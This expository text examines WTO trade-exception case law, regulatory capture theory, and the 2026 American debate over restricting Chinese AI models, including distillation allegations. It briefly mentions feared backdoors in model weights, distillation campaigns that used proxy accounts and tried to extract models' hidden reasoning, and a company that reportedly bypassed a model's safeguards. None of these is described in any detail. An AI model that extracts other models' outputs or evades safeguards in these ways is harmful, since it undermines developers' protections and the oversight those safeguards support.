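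Panels decide whether a measure is necessary by weighing the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with any reasonably available alternative that would meet the stated aim while restricting trade less. Because the government chooses its own level of protection, an alternative that leaves more risk than the government accepts does not show that the measure is unnecessary, even if it would restrict trade much less.

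The Appellate Body explained who must prove what in *US – Gambling* (2005). Antigua and Barbuda, which had an online betting industry, had challenged American federal laws against remote gambling. The judges read a US commitment on "other recreational services" as including gambling, and treated a total ban on cross-border betting as a quota of zero. The United States defended the laws as protection against organised crime, money laundering, fraud and gambling by children.

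A government in this position must first give evidence that its measure is necessary, but it need not identify and rule out every possible alternative. If the complaining country proposes one, the government must show that the alternative would not give the desired protection or is not reasonably available. An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, or if it would impose prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

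The first panel had faulted the United States for not consulting Antigua before banning the service. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the outcome of consultations was uncertain, so they could not be compared with the ban as a means of protection. Antigua had proposed no other alternative, and the Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary.

This division of the burden suits disputes in which one side knows far more than the other. A country challenging a ban on a hosted AI model could propose, without seeing any intelligence about the threat, that the developer use servers inside the restricting country. The restricting government would then have to explain what danger remained. It would have a good answer if it feared a backdoor in the weights, but would struggle to answer if it feared only that data would go abroad.

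### Exemptions that undo a rule

The United States still lost part of the gambling case. Both lists of ordinary exceptions open with a paragraph, called the chapeau, that governs how a government applies its measure. Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where similar conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade. An American statute on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets across state lines, so the United States could not show that it applied its ban equally to foreign and domestic companies taking such bets.

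The failure concerned even-handedness, applying the same rule to domestic and foreign products that pose the same risk. If remote betting endangers children, it does so whether the bookmaker is in Antigua or Kentucky. The exemption showed that something besides worry about children had shaped the law, though it did not prove that the worry was false.

*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) applied the same requirement to goods. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with a new outer layer, because they wear out sooner than new ones and so add to waste. Discarded tyres collect water in which dengue-carrying mosquitoes breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. The European Communities proposed alternatives, including better collection, recycling and controlled burning. The Appellate Body found that these either were already part of Brazil's policy or had their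 own risks and costs, and it accepted the ban as necessary for health.

The ban failed because Brazil still allowed two sets of imports. It accepted retreaded tyres from its partners in Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against it. Brazilian companies had also obtained court orders that let them import used tyres and retread them at home. A used tyre from Europe creates the same waste whether it is retreaded there or in Brazil.

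The lower panel had excused the Mercosur exemption partly because few tyres were imported under it. The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. It asked whether the reason for the discrimination was rationally connected to the ban's aim, and found that complying with a regional trade ruling was unrelated to reducing the risks from mosquitoes and smoke.

The two exemptions differ as evidence of motive. The Mercosur exemption gave foreign competitors access and resulted from a legal obligation, so it is little evidence of a wish to protect Brazilian firms. The used-tyre imports directly helped Brazilian retreaders, but judges had allowed them, and the officials who wrote the ban may not have wanted them. An unjustified exemption is therefore a reason to find out who created it and who benefits, but it doesn't by itself establish that the officials behind the rule intended protection.

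### Reading purpose from a measure's structure

In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages* (1996), the Appellate Body had already found a way to assess protection without determining officials' motives. The case concerned a Japanese system that taxed shochu, a mostly domestic spirit, much less than competing drinks such as whisky and brandy. The GATT forbids internal taxes that protect domestic production in this way. The Appellate Body said it could usually detect protection from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure" and did not need to sort through all the reasons legislators might have had.

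In practice, this meant comparing the taxes on competing products and asking who benefited from the difference. Whisky was taxed several times as heavily as shochu per degree of alcohol. Import duties also kept foreign-made shochu from gaining much of the market, so the lower tax mainly favoured Japanese producers. Both the size of the tax gap and the combined effect of the tax and the duties were evidence of protection.

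A measure can have the same effect without naming a country or a domestic product. In *Chile – Alcoholic Beverages* (1999), the tax on spirits rose with alcoholic strength, from 27% at up to 35 degrees to 47% above 39. About three-quarters of Chilean production fell in the lowest band and about 95% of imports in the highest. Most of the increase came within four degrees, and Chile's stated aims did not explain why. An AI rule that applied only above a certain number of users or amount of computing power would call for the same examination of which companies fall on either side of the threshold and whether the stated risk changes there.

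Structural evidence also has a weakness, since a measure may burden foreign products more because the risk is concentrated in them. The test is useful when the line between permitted and restricted products follows nationality or market position more closely than danger.

### The ruling on American clean-energy credits

A panel used this kind of evidence in January 2026 to reject an American defence of tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 climate and energy law. Clean-energy projects could claim a basic credit whatever the origin of their materials. Galbraith and Wu (2026) explain in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that projects received a bonus of 10 percentage points if all their structural steel and iron, and a rising share of their manufactured components, were American. That share was 40% before 2025 and was due to reach 55%.

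The United States did not dispute that the bonuses broke trade rules. Its only defence was that they were necessary to protect American public morals from Chinese conduct in renewable energy, including forced labour, theft and unfair competition. The panel accepted that objections to forced labour and theft were matters of public morals. It did not accept the broad claim about unfair competition, partly because the United States itself subsidised favoured industries and had issued executive orders seeking "dominance" in energy and AI.

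The panel then considered what the credits were for. The law did not mention public morals. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, reports that the panel examined remarks by the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and members of the Senate, and found that they had talked about energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. The panel distinguished between a measure adopted for a moral purpose and one that happens to serve a moral purpose nobody had in mind when adopting it.

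The design of the credits was also inconsistent with the moral defence. A project that used Chinese steel still received the basic credit, so the panel concluded that the steel condition "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". Steel from Canada, Japan or the European Union did not earn the bonus either, although the United States regarded these suppliers as sharing its objections to China's conduct. Even at the strictest threshold, 45% of the manufactured components could come from China. This pattern is much more likely if the aim was to support American factories than if it was to condemn forced labour.

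The defence failed at this point, so the panel did not consider less restrictive alternatives or the disguised-restriction clause. It recommended that the United States withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026. In February the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case.

The ruling is a clear example of a panel rejecting a government's stated aim, but the case was easy because American officials had openly promoted the credits as industrial policy and their lawyers supplied the moral purpose later. A bad legal defence also does not prove that a measure had no legitimate purpose. Naidu cites Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, who argues that the Trump administration could have justified the credits more plausibly on grounds of health or the conservation of natural resources, but did not want to defend its predecessor's climate policy.

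The panel's standard is also open to dispute. In a 2016 case about Colombian textile tariffs, the Appellate Body asked at this first stage only whether the measure was incapable of serving its stated aim, and left the harder questions to the necessity test. The 2026 panel required evidence that the aim had guided the measure. Without a working Appellate Body, nobody can settle which approach is right.

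Governments can also learn from the ruling. Zhou (2026) concludes in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* that a state must not adopt policies like those it calls immoral. Naidu advises developing countries to refer, in the legislative record of a new measure, to the exception they may later invoke. That is sound legal advice, but it makes official statements less reliable as evidence. The structure of a measure deserves more weight than its wording, because changing who pays and who is exempt is harder than changing a preamble.

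### Whether to borrow these tests for security claims

The United States kept the two kinds of defence apart in the tax-credit case. USTR (2025) invoked the security exception for a separate rule that excluded "foreign entities of concern" from the supply chains of vehicles eligible for a tax credit. Congress ended that credit, China withdrew its claim, and the panel never considered the exception.

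Galbraith and Wu think the ruling may encourage governments to plead security more often, because panels then defer to them much more. This is the main practical argument for applying the stricter tests to security claims. If the label alone determines how closely a measure is examined, a government with a weak case has a strong incentive to choose the security label. Naidu warns that the American proposal to end panel review would create a "zone of immunity", mostly for powerful states, and notes that three-quarters of WTO members could adopt it. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog warned in 2020 that digital trade agreements offer companies little of the certainty they promise if governments can easily invoke security to block data flows.

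The treaty's wording supports the critics. Article XX requires a measure to be necessary, while Article XXI leaves that judgment to the government, and the drafters presumably intended the difference. The tests are also hard to apply when the threat comes from a hostile state. Brazil could estimate how many tyres would become waste, but a government that fears a hidden backdoor faces an opponent who adapts, and it may have no past incidents to help it estimate the chance of an attack.

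The defenders' best answer is that the stricter tests still let a government decide how much risk to accept. A state that will tolerate no risk of a foreign backdoor can reject an alternative that only reduces that risk. But it would then have to explain why it tolerates the same risk elsewhere, such as in a domestic product built on the same foreign weights.

The objection about competence is strongest against weighing how much a measure contributes to security, since that requires judging the threat. It is weaker against comparing exemptions, which usually requires only the text of the rule and a list of the products on the market. A government may still have a sound reason to treat two suppliers differently, such as confidence that an ally would not misuse its access. The GATS allows for this by forbidding arbitrary discrimination only between countries where like conditions prevail.

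The competence objection applies to panels in Geneva. A domestic inspector with a security clearance can read the threat assessment, ask which alternatives officials considered, and check whether they rejected them for security reasons or because of cost. The treaty defers to governments, but a government can still apply the stricter tests to itself.

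## How companies obtain protection through security policy, and the traces it leaves

An inspector who can read the threat assessment behind a ban should also ask who supplied its claims. Officials learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that build it, and some of those companies would earn more if a foreign rival left the market. Economists call the resulting problem regulatory capture, when public regulation serves the industry it governs at the expense of that industry's rivals and customers. Their theories predict who will ask for a restriction and who will gain from it, and an inspector can check these predictions against the American debate over Chinese models in the summer of 2026.

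### Concentrated producers and scattered users

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out, which they can't do alone. Producers usually win fights over such rules because they are few and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a restriction costs a million users $100 a year each and gives two producers $40 million each. The users lose more in total, but none of them would spend more than $100 to stop it, while each producer could spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead.

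Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits had a public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, and states with better roads did allow heavier trucks. But states also allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned them, and where rail freight travelled too far for trucks to compete much with the railways. Both the public purpose and the interests of rival businesses had shaped the limits.

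Sam Peltzman added in 1976 that politicians need votes as well as money, so they rarely give producers everything. They extend a restriction only until going further would lose them more support among users than it would gain them from the industry. A modest measure can therefore also result from lobbying. A government that bars a foreign model only from its own offices may have judged the risk carefully, or it may have given domestic developers as much protection as other voters would tolerate.

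Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how a business can profit from someone else's moral argument. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on religious grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please the bootleggers while quoting the Baptists. This can happen without anyone lying and without the two groups ever meeting. In a dispute over AI, an intelligence officer who fears a Chinese backdoor could be the Baptist, and an American developer with a cheaper Chinese rival could be the bootlegger. A company whose staff sincerely believe that a rival's product is dangerous would be both.

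### A formula for bought protection

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman turned this contest into a mathematical model in 1994. Organised industries offer politicians contributions in return for tariffs, and the government sets each tariff to maximise a weighted sum of contributions and public welfare. The tariff for an industry then satisfies

t/(1+t) = [(I − α)/(a + α)] · (z/e)

where

- t is the tariff as a share of the world price;
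- I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it has none;
- α is the share of the population that belongs to some organised industry;
- a is the weight the government gives to a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions;
- z is domestic output divided by imports;
- e is the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1%.

A high z raises the tariff because domestic producers earn the higher price on a large output, while the tariff distorts only a small volume of imports. A high e lowers the tariff because buyers give up more imports and so lose more. α appears because lobby members are also consumers who want other industries' products to be cheap.

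Suppose one industry is organised and another is not, and each produces three times as much as the country imports, so z is 3. Suppose also that e is 2, a fifth of the population belongs to organised industries, and the government weights welfare at 4.8. For the organised industry, the right-hand side is (0.8/5) × 1.5, or 0.24, which gives a tariff of about 32%. For the unorganised one, it is (−0.2/5) × 1.5, or −0.06, which gives a tariff of about −6%. The government would subsidise imports that compete with the unorganised industry because members of organised industries want to buy them cheaply and nobody lobbies to protect the unorganised industry.

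Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, compared the model with American trade protection in 1983. The pattern across industries was consistent with the model's basic predictions, but they estimated that the government gave welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight of contributions. At those weights, the organised industry in the example would get a tariff of only 1.4% to 2.4%. Taken literally, a weight of 50 means that $100 million in contributions would persuade the government to accept at most $2 million of harm to the public.

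Either contributions buy little protection, or companies influence policy in ways the model leaves out. The model also predicts import subsidies for industries that have no lobby, but in practice these industries tend to receive some protection. The economist Kala Krishna raised a more basic doubt by simulating a simpler economy in which organised industries get protection whenever imports surge. The standard test, applied to that economy, still gave estimates consistent with Grossman and Helpman's model. The American data may therefore show only that governments help organised industries when imports surge, not that anyone paid for the help.

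### Why a ban differs from a tariff

The formula gives a tariff rate, but a ban is all or nothing. A ban also lacks the revenue from a tariff that partly makes up for what consumers lose. A percentage tariff couldn't restrict an open-weight model that people download for free. The formula also assumes many competing producers who take the world price as given. But the most capable closed models come from a handful of American companies, which could raise their prices if a ban removed the cheap alternative. They would therefore have more reason to want a ban than the formula implies.

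It also leaves out security. A simple extension would have the government adopt a ban if C + a(S − L) is greater than zero, where C is the contributions on offer, S is the security benefit as officials estimate it, and L is the net economic loss. If a is 50, contributions of $100 million change the decision only when the estimated security benefit falls short of the loss by less than $2 million. But nobody can measure the security benefit of keeping out an AI model that might contain a backdoor, and a company that persuades officials to double their estimate of S would achieve far more than it could with any plausible donation. In security policy, companies therefore probably influence officials more through the information they provide than through money.

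### Where to look for a commercial motive

The theory suggests looking first at who asked for a measure. A domestic competitor gains from a ban whether or not the danger is real, so its support is weak evidence of the motive behind the ban. The order of events is stronger evidence. If the company asked for the ban before any agency had assessed the threat, the agency may have looked for a reason to justify it. If the assessment came first, the company may only have welcomed a decision that officials would have made anyway.

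Drafts of laws and rules can show a company's influence more directly. Legislators and agencies often borrow technical wording from companies, sometimes because nobody else knows the subject, so a copied definition of "model weights" proves little. Copying is much harder to explain innocently when the borrowed text sets a threshold that exempts the company's own products.

A domestic firm's gains are suspicious when they depend on where a rule draws its lines, for instance when the rule exempts a domestic product built on the same foreign weights it restricts. But the gains can also go mainly to foreign firms, which makes it harder to argue that domestic industry captured the policy. The American bans on Huawei's telecom equipment mainly opened the market to European and South Korean suppliers, because the United States had no large producer of its own.

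Exemptions are better evidence of motive than the original ban because officials have to decide many similar cases, and an outsider can compare those they approved with those they refused. Objections from companies that use the restricted product are weaker evidence, because these companies lose a cheap supplier whether the ban is sincere or protectionist and will probably object either way. Their objections are most useful when they include a less restrictive alternative.

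### Political ties and tariff exemptions

The best data on exemptions come from the tariffs that the Trump administration imposed on Chinese goods from July 2018. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exempt a product. Its stated criteria were whether the tariff would severely harm American interests, whether a substitute was available from outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 7,015 requests with the applicants' campaign contributions and lobbying. They used spending from the 2016 election cycle, about two years before the tariffs, so companies could not have donated to win an exemption.

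USTR approved 1,022 requests, or 14.6%. A one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republicans, whose party held the White House, raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending raised it by 2.15 points. Requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to be approved, so both political ties and the official criteria affected decisions. Fotak and colleagues estimate that about 928 requests would have succeeded without political ties. The difference of 94 is a net figure, so it excludes further cases in which one company's gain of an exemption offset another's loss.

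Lobbying may have helped by giving officials better information about a product. The penalty for donating to Democrats is hard to explain that way, since there is no clear reason why those donors would have worse arguments about the supply of a machine part. Fotak and colleagues therefore interpret the results for contributions as evidence of an exchange of favours. Approvals were valuable to applicants, whose share prices rose by about 0.55% more than expected over five days, a gain of $51 million for the median company.

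They found no such relationship in the separate exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, although the government had justified those tariffs on national security grounds. An inspector general oversaw the Commerce Department's handling of these requests, whereas the China exemptions had no effective oversight. The contrast suggests that oversight can limit favouritism, though the two programmes also differed in their products and applicants. The study covers a single administration, as Fotak and colleagues acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute, and it shows how officials granted exemptions from a tariff, not why they imposed it. If an AI restriction allowed waivers, researchers could make the same kind of comparison once officials had decided enough requests.

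### Four measures the administration shelved

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at a cost roughly 40% lower, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Within days, American officials were again discussing restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four measures that the administration had considered in 2025 and dropped:

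- The Commerce Department would have put several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director's office would have issued an advisory on threats from Chinese AI developers, which would in practice have discouraged American companies from using their models.
- An executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
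- Commerce would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-weight models, and it circulated draft rules inside the administration.

Axios attributes the first three measures to one unnamed person close to the administration and the fourth to another. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

Some of these designs fit a security purpose poorly. The Entity List controls what Americans send to a foreign firm, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it puzzling to use export controls against something American companies import. The hosting order would have worked as a ban because no host can rule out a backdoor, even though the user's data would have stayed with an American company. A fear of backdoors could still explain the order.

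The same unnamed source who described the first three measures said leading AI labs, or their allies, approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If true, this is the pattern capture theory predicts. But the source did not identify any lab or meeting, and "allies" could mean almost anyone. Lawfare repeated the claim but attributed it to the same Axios source, so its article adds no support. Visitor logs, emails or a draft text from one of the labs would be independent evidence for the claim.

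In 2025, officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation stopped all four measures, which is evidence against successful capture. Axios reported that some of those officials had since left and that security hawks had gained influence, which would help explain why the idea returned in July 2026 without any new pressure from industry. Kimi K3's success would also explain the idea's return, and it gave both the hawks and the American labs more reason to act.

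### What Sacks and the AI companies said

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, wrote on X that the leading closed labs were already a duopoly by revenue and "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A few days earlier, he had warned Axios against controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". Sacks knew the administration's internal debates, but he had opposed AI regulation for years, and in these statements he gave no details of a request by either company.

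Techdirt's *The Corrupt, Xenophobic Hysteria Behind The 'TikTok Ban'* (2026) argues that politicians invoke privacy and security whenever a Chinese product beats American ones, citing TikTok, electric cars and 5G equipment. It points out that the same politicians have never passed a basic national privacy law that would bind American companies. If a ban is meant to protect privacy, that is a serious failure to treat Chinese and American companies equally. The objection is weaker against a ban meant to stop foreign espionage, which a privacy law would not prevent.

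Users of Chinese models objected, as the theory predicts. Nearly 200 American startups argued that restrictions would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed developers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). DoorDash's technology chief had said that month that a Moonshot model offered better quality at a lower cost. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) warned that a British ban would most hurt firms that can't afford the largest American labs' models. It cited an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

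Much larger companies made a better-known protest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted their open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The letter's many signers ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They include chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and businesses that mainly use AI, such as DoorDash, Uber and Spotify. Google and OpenAI signed after its first release.

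OpenAI's signature on the letter is weak evidence against Sacks's claim that both leading labs wanted to eliminate open competition. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still support a ban on Chinese models, as long as American open models remained legal. Some signers, including Arcee AI and Reflection, develop open models and would gain from that outcome.

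### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He conceded that banning American businesses from using them "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal. Such a ban would also not address the dangers he fears most. An authoritarian state could still secretly build a powerful model for its army, and people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

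Amodei instead supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access to powerful models helps defenders, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years.

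The post is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was not asking for a general ban in July 2026. If a company that wanted a ban said publicly that it would not improve security, opponents could quote the statement against the company. The post does not rule out private requests by others, and Anthropic still has a commercial interest in the policies it does support. Chip controls slow its Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation would raise their costs. Just Security suspects that Anthropic would use unproven distillation claims to remove Chinese open models while sparing American ones. That reading goes further than the post, in which Amodei rejects a blanket ban as a remedy for distillation but does not say which penalties he would accept. The testing proposal is easier to defend as even-handed because it would apply to models from any country.

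### Warnings that need little evidence

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how a government could drive companies away from Chinese models without banning them. *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model, reproduces his post in full. Ball guessed that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around the models. In his account, agencies would issue informal guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin saying that Chinese models may contain backdoors, and banks and other regulated businesses would back off. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote. He thought large cloud companies should still feel safe enough to host the models, since startups would otherwise turn to less reliable hosts.

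Sacks and others took this as a proposal from an OpenAI executive to remove a competitor. Notes to the podcast The AI Daily Brief quote Sacks objecting to "the deliberate exploitation of fear and uncertainty". Mowshowitz argues that Ball was predicting what officials would do, as he had often done before joining OpenAI, and that Ball opposes a ban. The post partly supports both readings, because it begins as a forecast but also explains how much pressure would work best. Ball later said that OpenAI did not censor him, but that hostile replies had made it impossible to keep writing as he used to. None of this shows that OpenAI asked an agency for a warning.

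Ball also said that several federal departments, NASA and Congress had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI on "ill-justified claims of danger". Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Pentagon, replied that Congress had openly passed a law in 2026 that restricts some uses of models from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, and allows waivers. A public vote makes it easier to find out who supported a measure. But Michael addressed only one company's models and did not say whether the departments had evidence for their own blocks.

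Whatever Ball intended, he identified a weakness in official warnings. A bank's compliance department can't test a backdoor claim and has little to gain from ignoring it, so a poorly supported warning may reduce sales almost as much as a well-supported one. An agency with a sincere concern could reduce this problem by naming the model version, the test and the kind of use that is unsafe. Companies that use the model differently, such as by running the weights offline, could then also judge whether the warning applies to them.

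### Distillation as a commercial injury

The US government's most detailed complaint against Chinese developers is that they copied American companies' models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through proxy accounts. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After Kimi K3's release, officials alleged that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said open source was "not open season on American IP".

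On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's summary, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the companies had drawn billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. CyberInsider reported that operators spread their requests across pools of accounts and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations", and tried to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. The advisory also lists which American models each company targeted, so it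 is much more specific than the bulletin Ball had imagined.

The companies' answers are less detailed. Just Security reports that Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models and credited its own innovations, whereas Notebookcheck says the company neither confirmed nor denied the claim. A Moonshot employee said Fable had become public on 1 July, only two weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. Anthropic's launch announcement is dated 9 June, but even five weeks would be very little time to collect the data and train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American allegations on 27 July and threatened countermeasures.

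Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, also doubts the claim about Fable. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that developers mainly use distillation, or training on another model's answers, early in the later stages of training to teach a new model how to reason in an unfamiliar field. They typically use around a million prompts. Much work follows, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Given the dates, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

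Lambert's argument does not rule out that Moonshot distilled earlier models. Mowshowitz cites testers who found that Kimi K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude, one of them in about a tenth of attempts, and Lambert says that training on Claude's outputs produces this behaviour. The agencies and Lambert disagree about how much distillation contributes. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Lambert says it gives a developer a useful start but leaves most of the work to be done. Logs of requests can show how many tokens a company extracted, but not how much this improved its model.

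Even if every allegation is true, the direct injury is commercial. American developers paid for research, and competitors got some of the benefit without paying the full cost. If Moonshot learned from Claude, that does not put a customer in Ohio who runs Kimi K3 at greater risk of espionage. Just Security calls it a clear abuse to enforce a company's intellectual property through national security powers. It recommends taking such claims to the US International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products after hearing evidence from both sides. A distillation claim might be hard to win there, since the practice is common and the open letter defends it as a legitimate technique, so a company has some reason to prefer a security agency, where it may not have to prove infringement.

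Distillation also raises a genuine security concern. Amodei contends that it partly defeats the export controls by letting Chinese developers build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. If those models help China's army or intelligence services, the harm goes beyond lost revenue. This argument supports blocking the proxy accounts or penalising the companies that run them. It gives much weaker support to a ban on using weights that are already public, because the Chinese developer would keep its improved model under such a ban and lose only some income and influence. The commercial explanation therefore becomes more likely when officials cite distillation as the reason for such a ban.

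### Companies that gain from a ban, and companies that lose

A company can profit from a restriction and still be right about the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI would be among the first to notice mass extraction from their own models, and few outsiders could detect it. If officials ignored everyone with a financial interest, they would lose the advice of many people who understand the technology. It makes more sense to check those people's claims independently, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did when it ran its own tests of Kimi K3.

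Companies also lobby against restrictions. Some of the largest companies in the world oppose a ban, so Stigler's contrast between a few rich producers and many scattered users doesn't describe this market well. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model. In August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing a share of the revenue from hosting Kimi K3, within weeks of signing a letter against restrictions on open models. Their influence may be one reason a White House framework for reviewing new AI models excludes open ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

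Companies also use the threat from China to argue against regulation of their own products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how American developers and politicians argue that safety rules would help Beijing, and cites OpenAI's warning to the government about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Lobbying can therefore influence a decision to leave a foreign model on the market as much as a decision to ban it. To find out whether industry had shaped the policy, an inspector would need records of officials' meetings with Nvidia and Microsoft as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic.

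## When a strong home industry is itself the security aim

Under capture theory, higher profits for domestic AI developers are a private gain. A government can reply that without those developers, the country's army, banks and hospitals would depend on models from a rival state, which could raise prices, withhold new versions or cut off access. On this view, protecting the industry is a security policy. Proof that officials wanted to shield domestic firms would then not show whether their security concern was sincere, because officials with a sincere concern would also want to shield those firms.

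### From the Navigation Acts to economic security

Adam Smith, a famous critic of trade barriers, accepted a version of this argument. From 1651, England's Navigation Acts reserved much of its sea trade for English ships with mostly English crews. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith conceded that the acts made imports more expensive and exports cheaper, but he defended them because the navy drew its sailors from merchant ships and defence was "of much more importance than opulence". He thought hatred of the Dutch might have inspired some of the rules, but that a calm strategist would also have wanted to weaken Dutch sea power.

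Governments now apply the argument far beyond shipping. Section 232, the American law behind the steel tariffs, requires officials to consider how foreign competition affects the economic welfare of domestic industries. The National Security Strategy of 2017 declared that economic security is national security, and the European Union's economic security strategy of 2023 lists among the main risks the use of economic dependencies as a weapon. The WTO's steel panel did not accept an industry's lost sales as an emergency, but it was interpreting a treaty, so its ruling does not show that dependence is harmless.

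### Displacement by cheap open models

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) makes this argument about AI and separates it from espionage. The report's table of risks has one category for intelligence collection and access to data, and another for "economic leverage", meaning dependencies that China could use for coercion or to dominate a market. The second risk can remain when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. For instance, if Alibaba's Qwen became the standard model on phones and other devices, Alibaba could influence chip design by choosing which hardware makers received the information they need to run it well.

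Remler also argues in Just Security that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes the roughly $700 billion that American companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year as a bet that today's products will earn enough to fund the next breakthrough. The research may stop if cheap Chinese models take that revenue.

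Developers have moved towards Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites figures showing that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But a country can lose users and still be able to build models. By the count Luong uses, American organisations added 409 open models between 2022 and 2025, and Chinese ones added 305. Most of the $700 billion also supports companies whose best models are closed, and a poor return for their investors would threaten national capacity only if those companies cut back development.

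Sequoia Capital notes that Western labs now use Chinese open models as teacher models and as sources of synthetic training data. A ban on those models would therefore take a tool away from some of the developers it was supposed to protect.

### The risk of being cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might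 be switched off overnight. International access to Fable returned on 1 July.

The episode shows that Washington can cut off a hosted model within days. It is weaker evidence that Washington would do so to put pressure on Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* points out that the cause is disputed and the letter is unpublished. Officials acted after another company reported bypassing Mythos's safeguards, while Anthropic called the matter a narrow misunderstanding. A government planning for a crisis still has to consider what a supplier's home country can do, whatever its reasons were last time.

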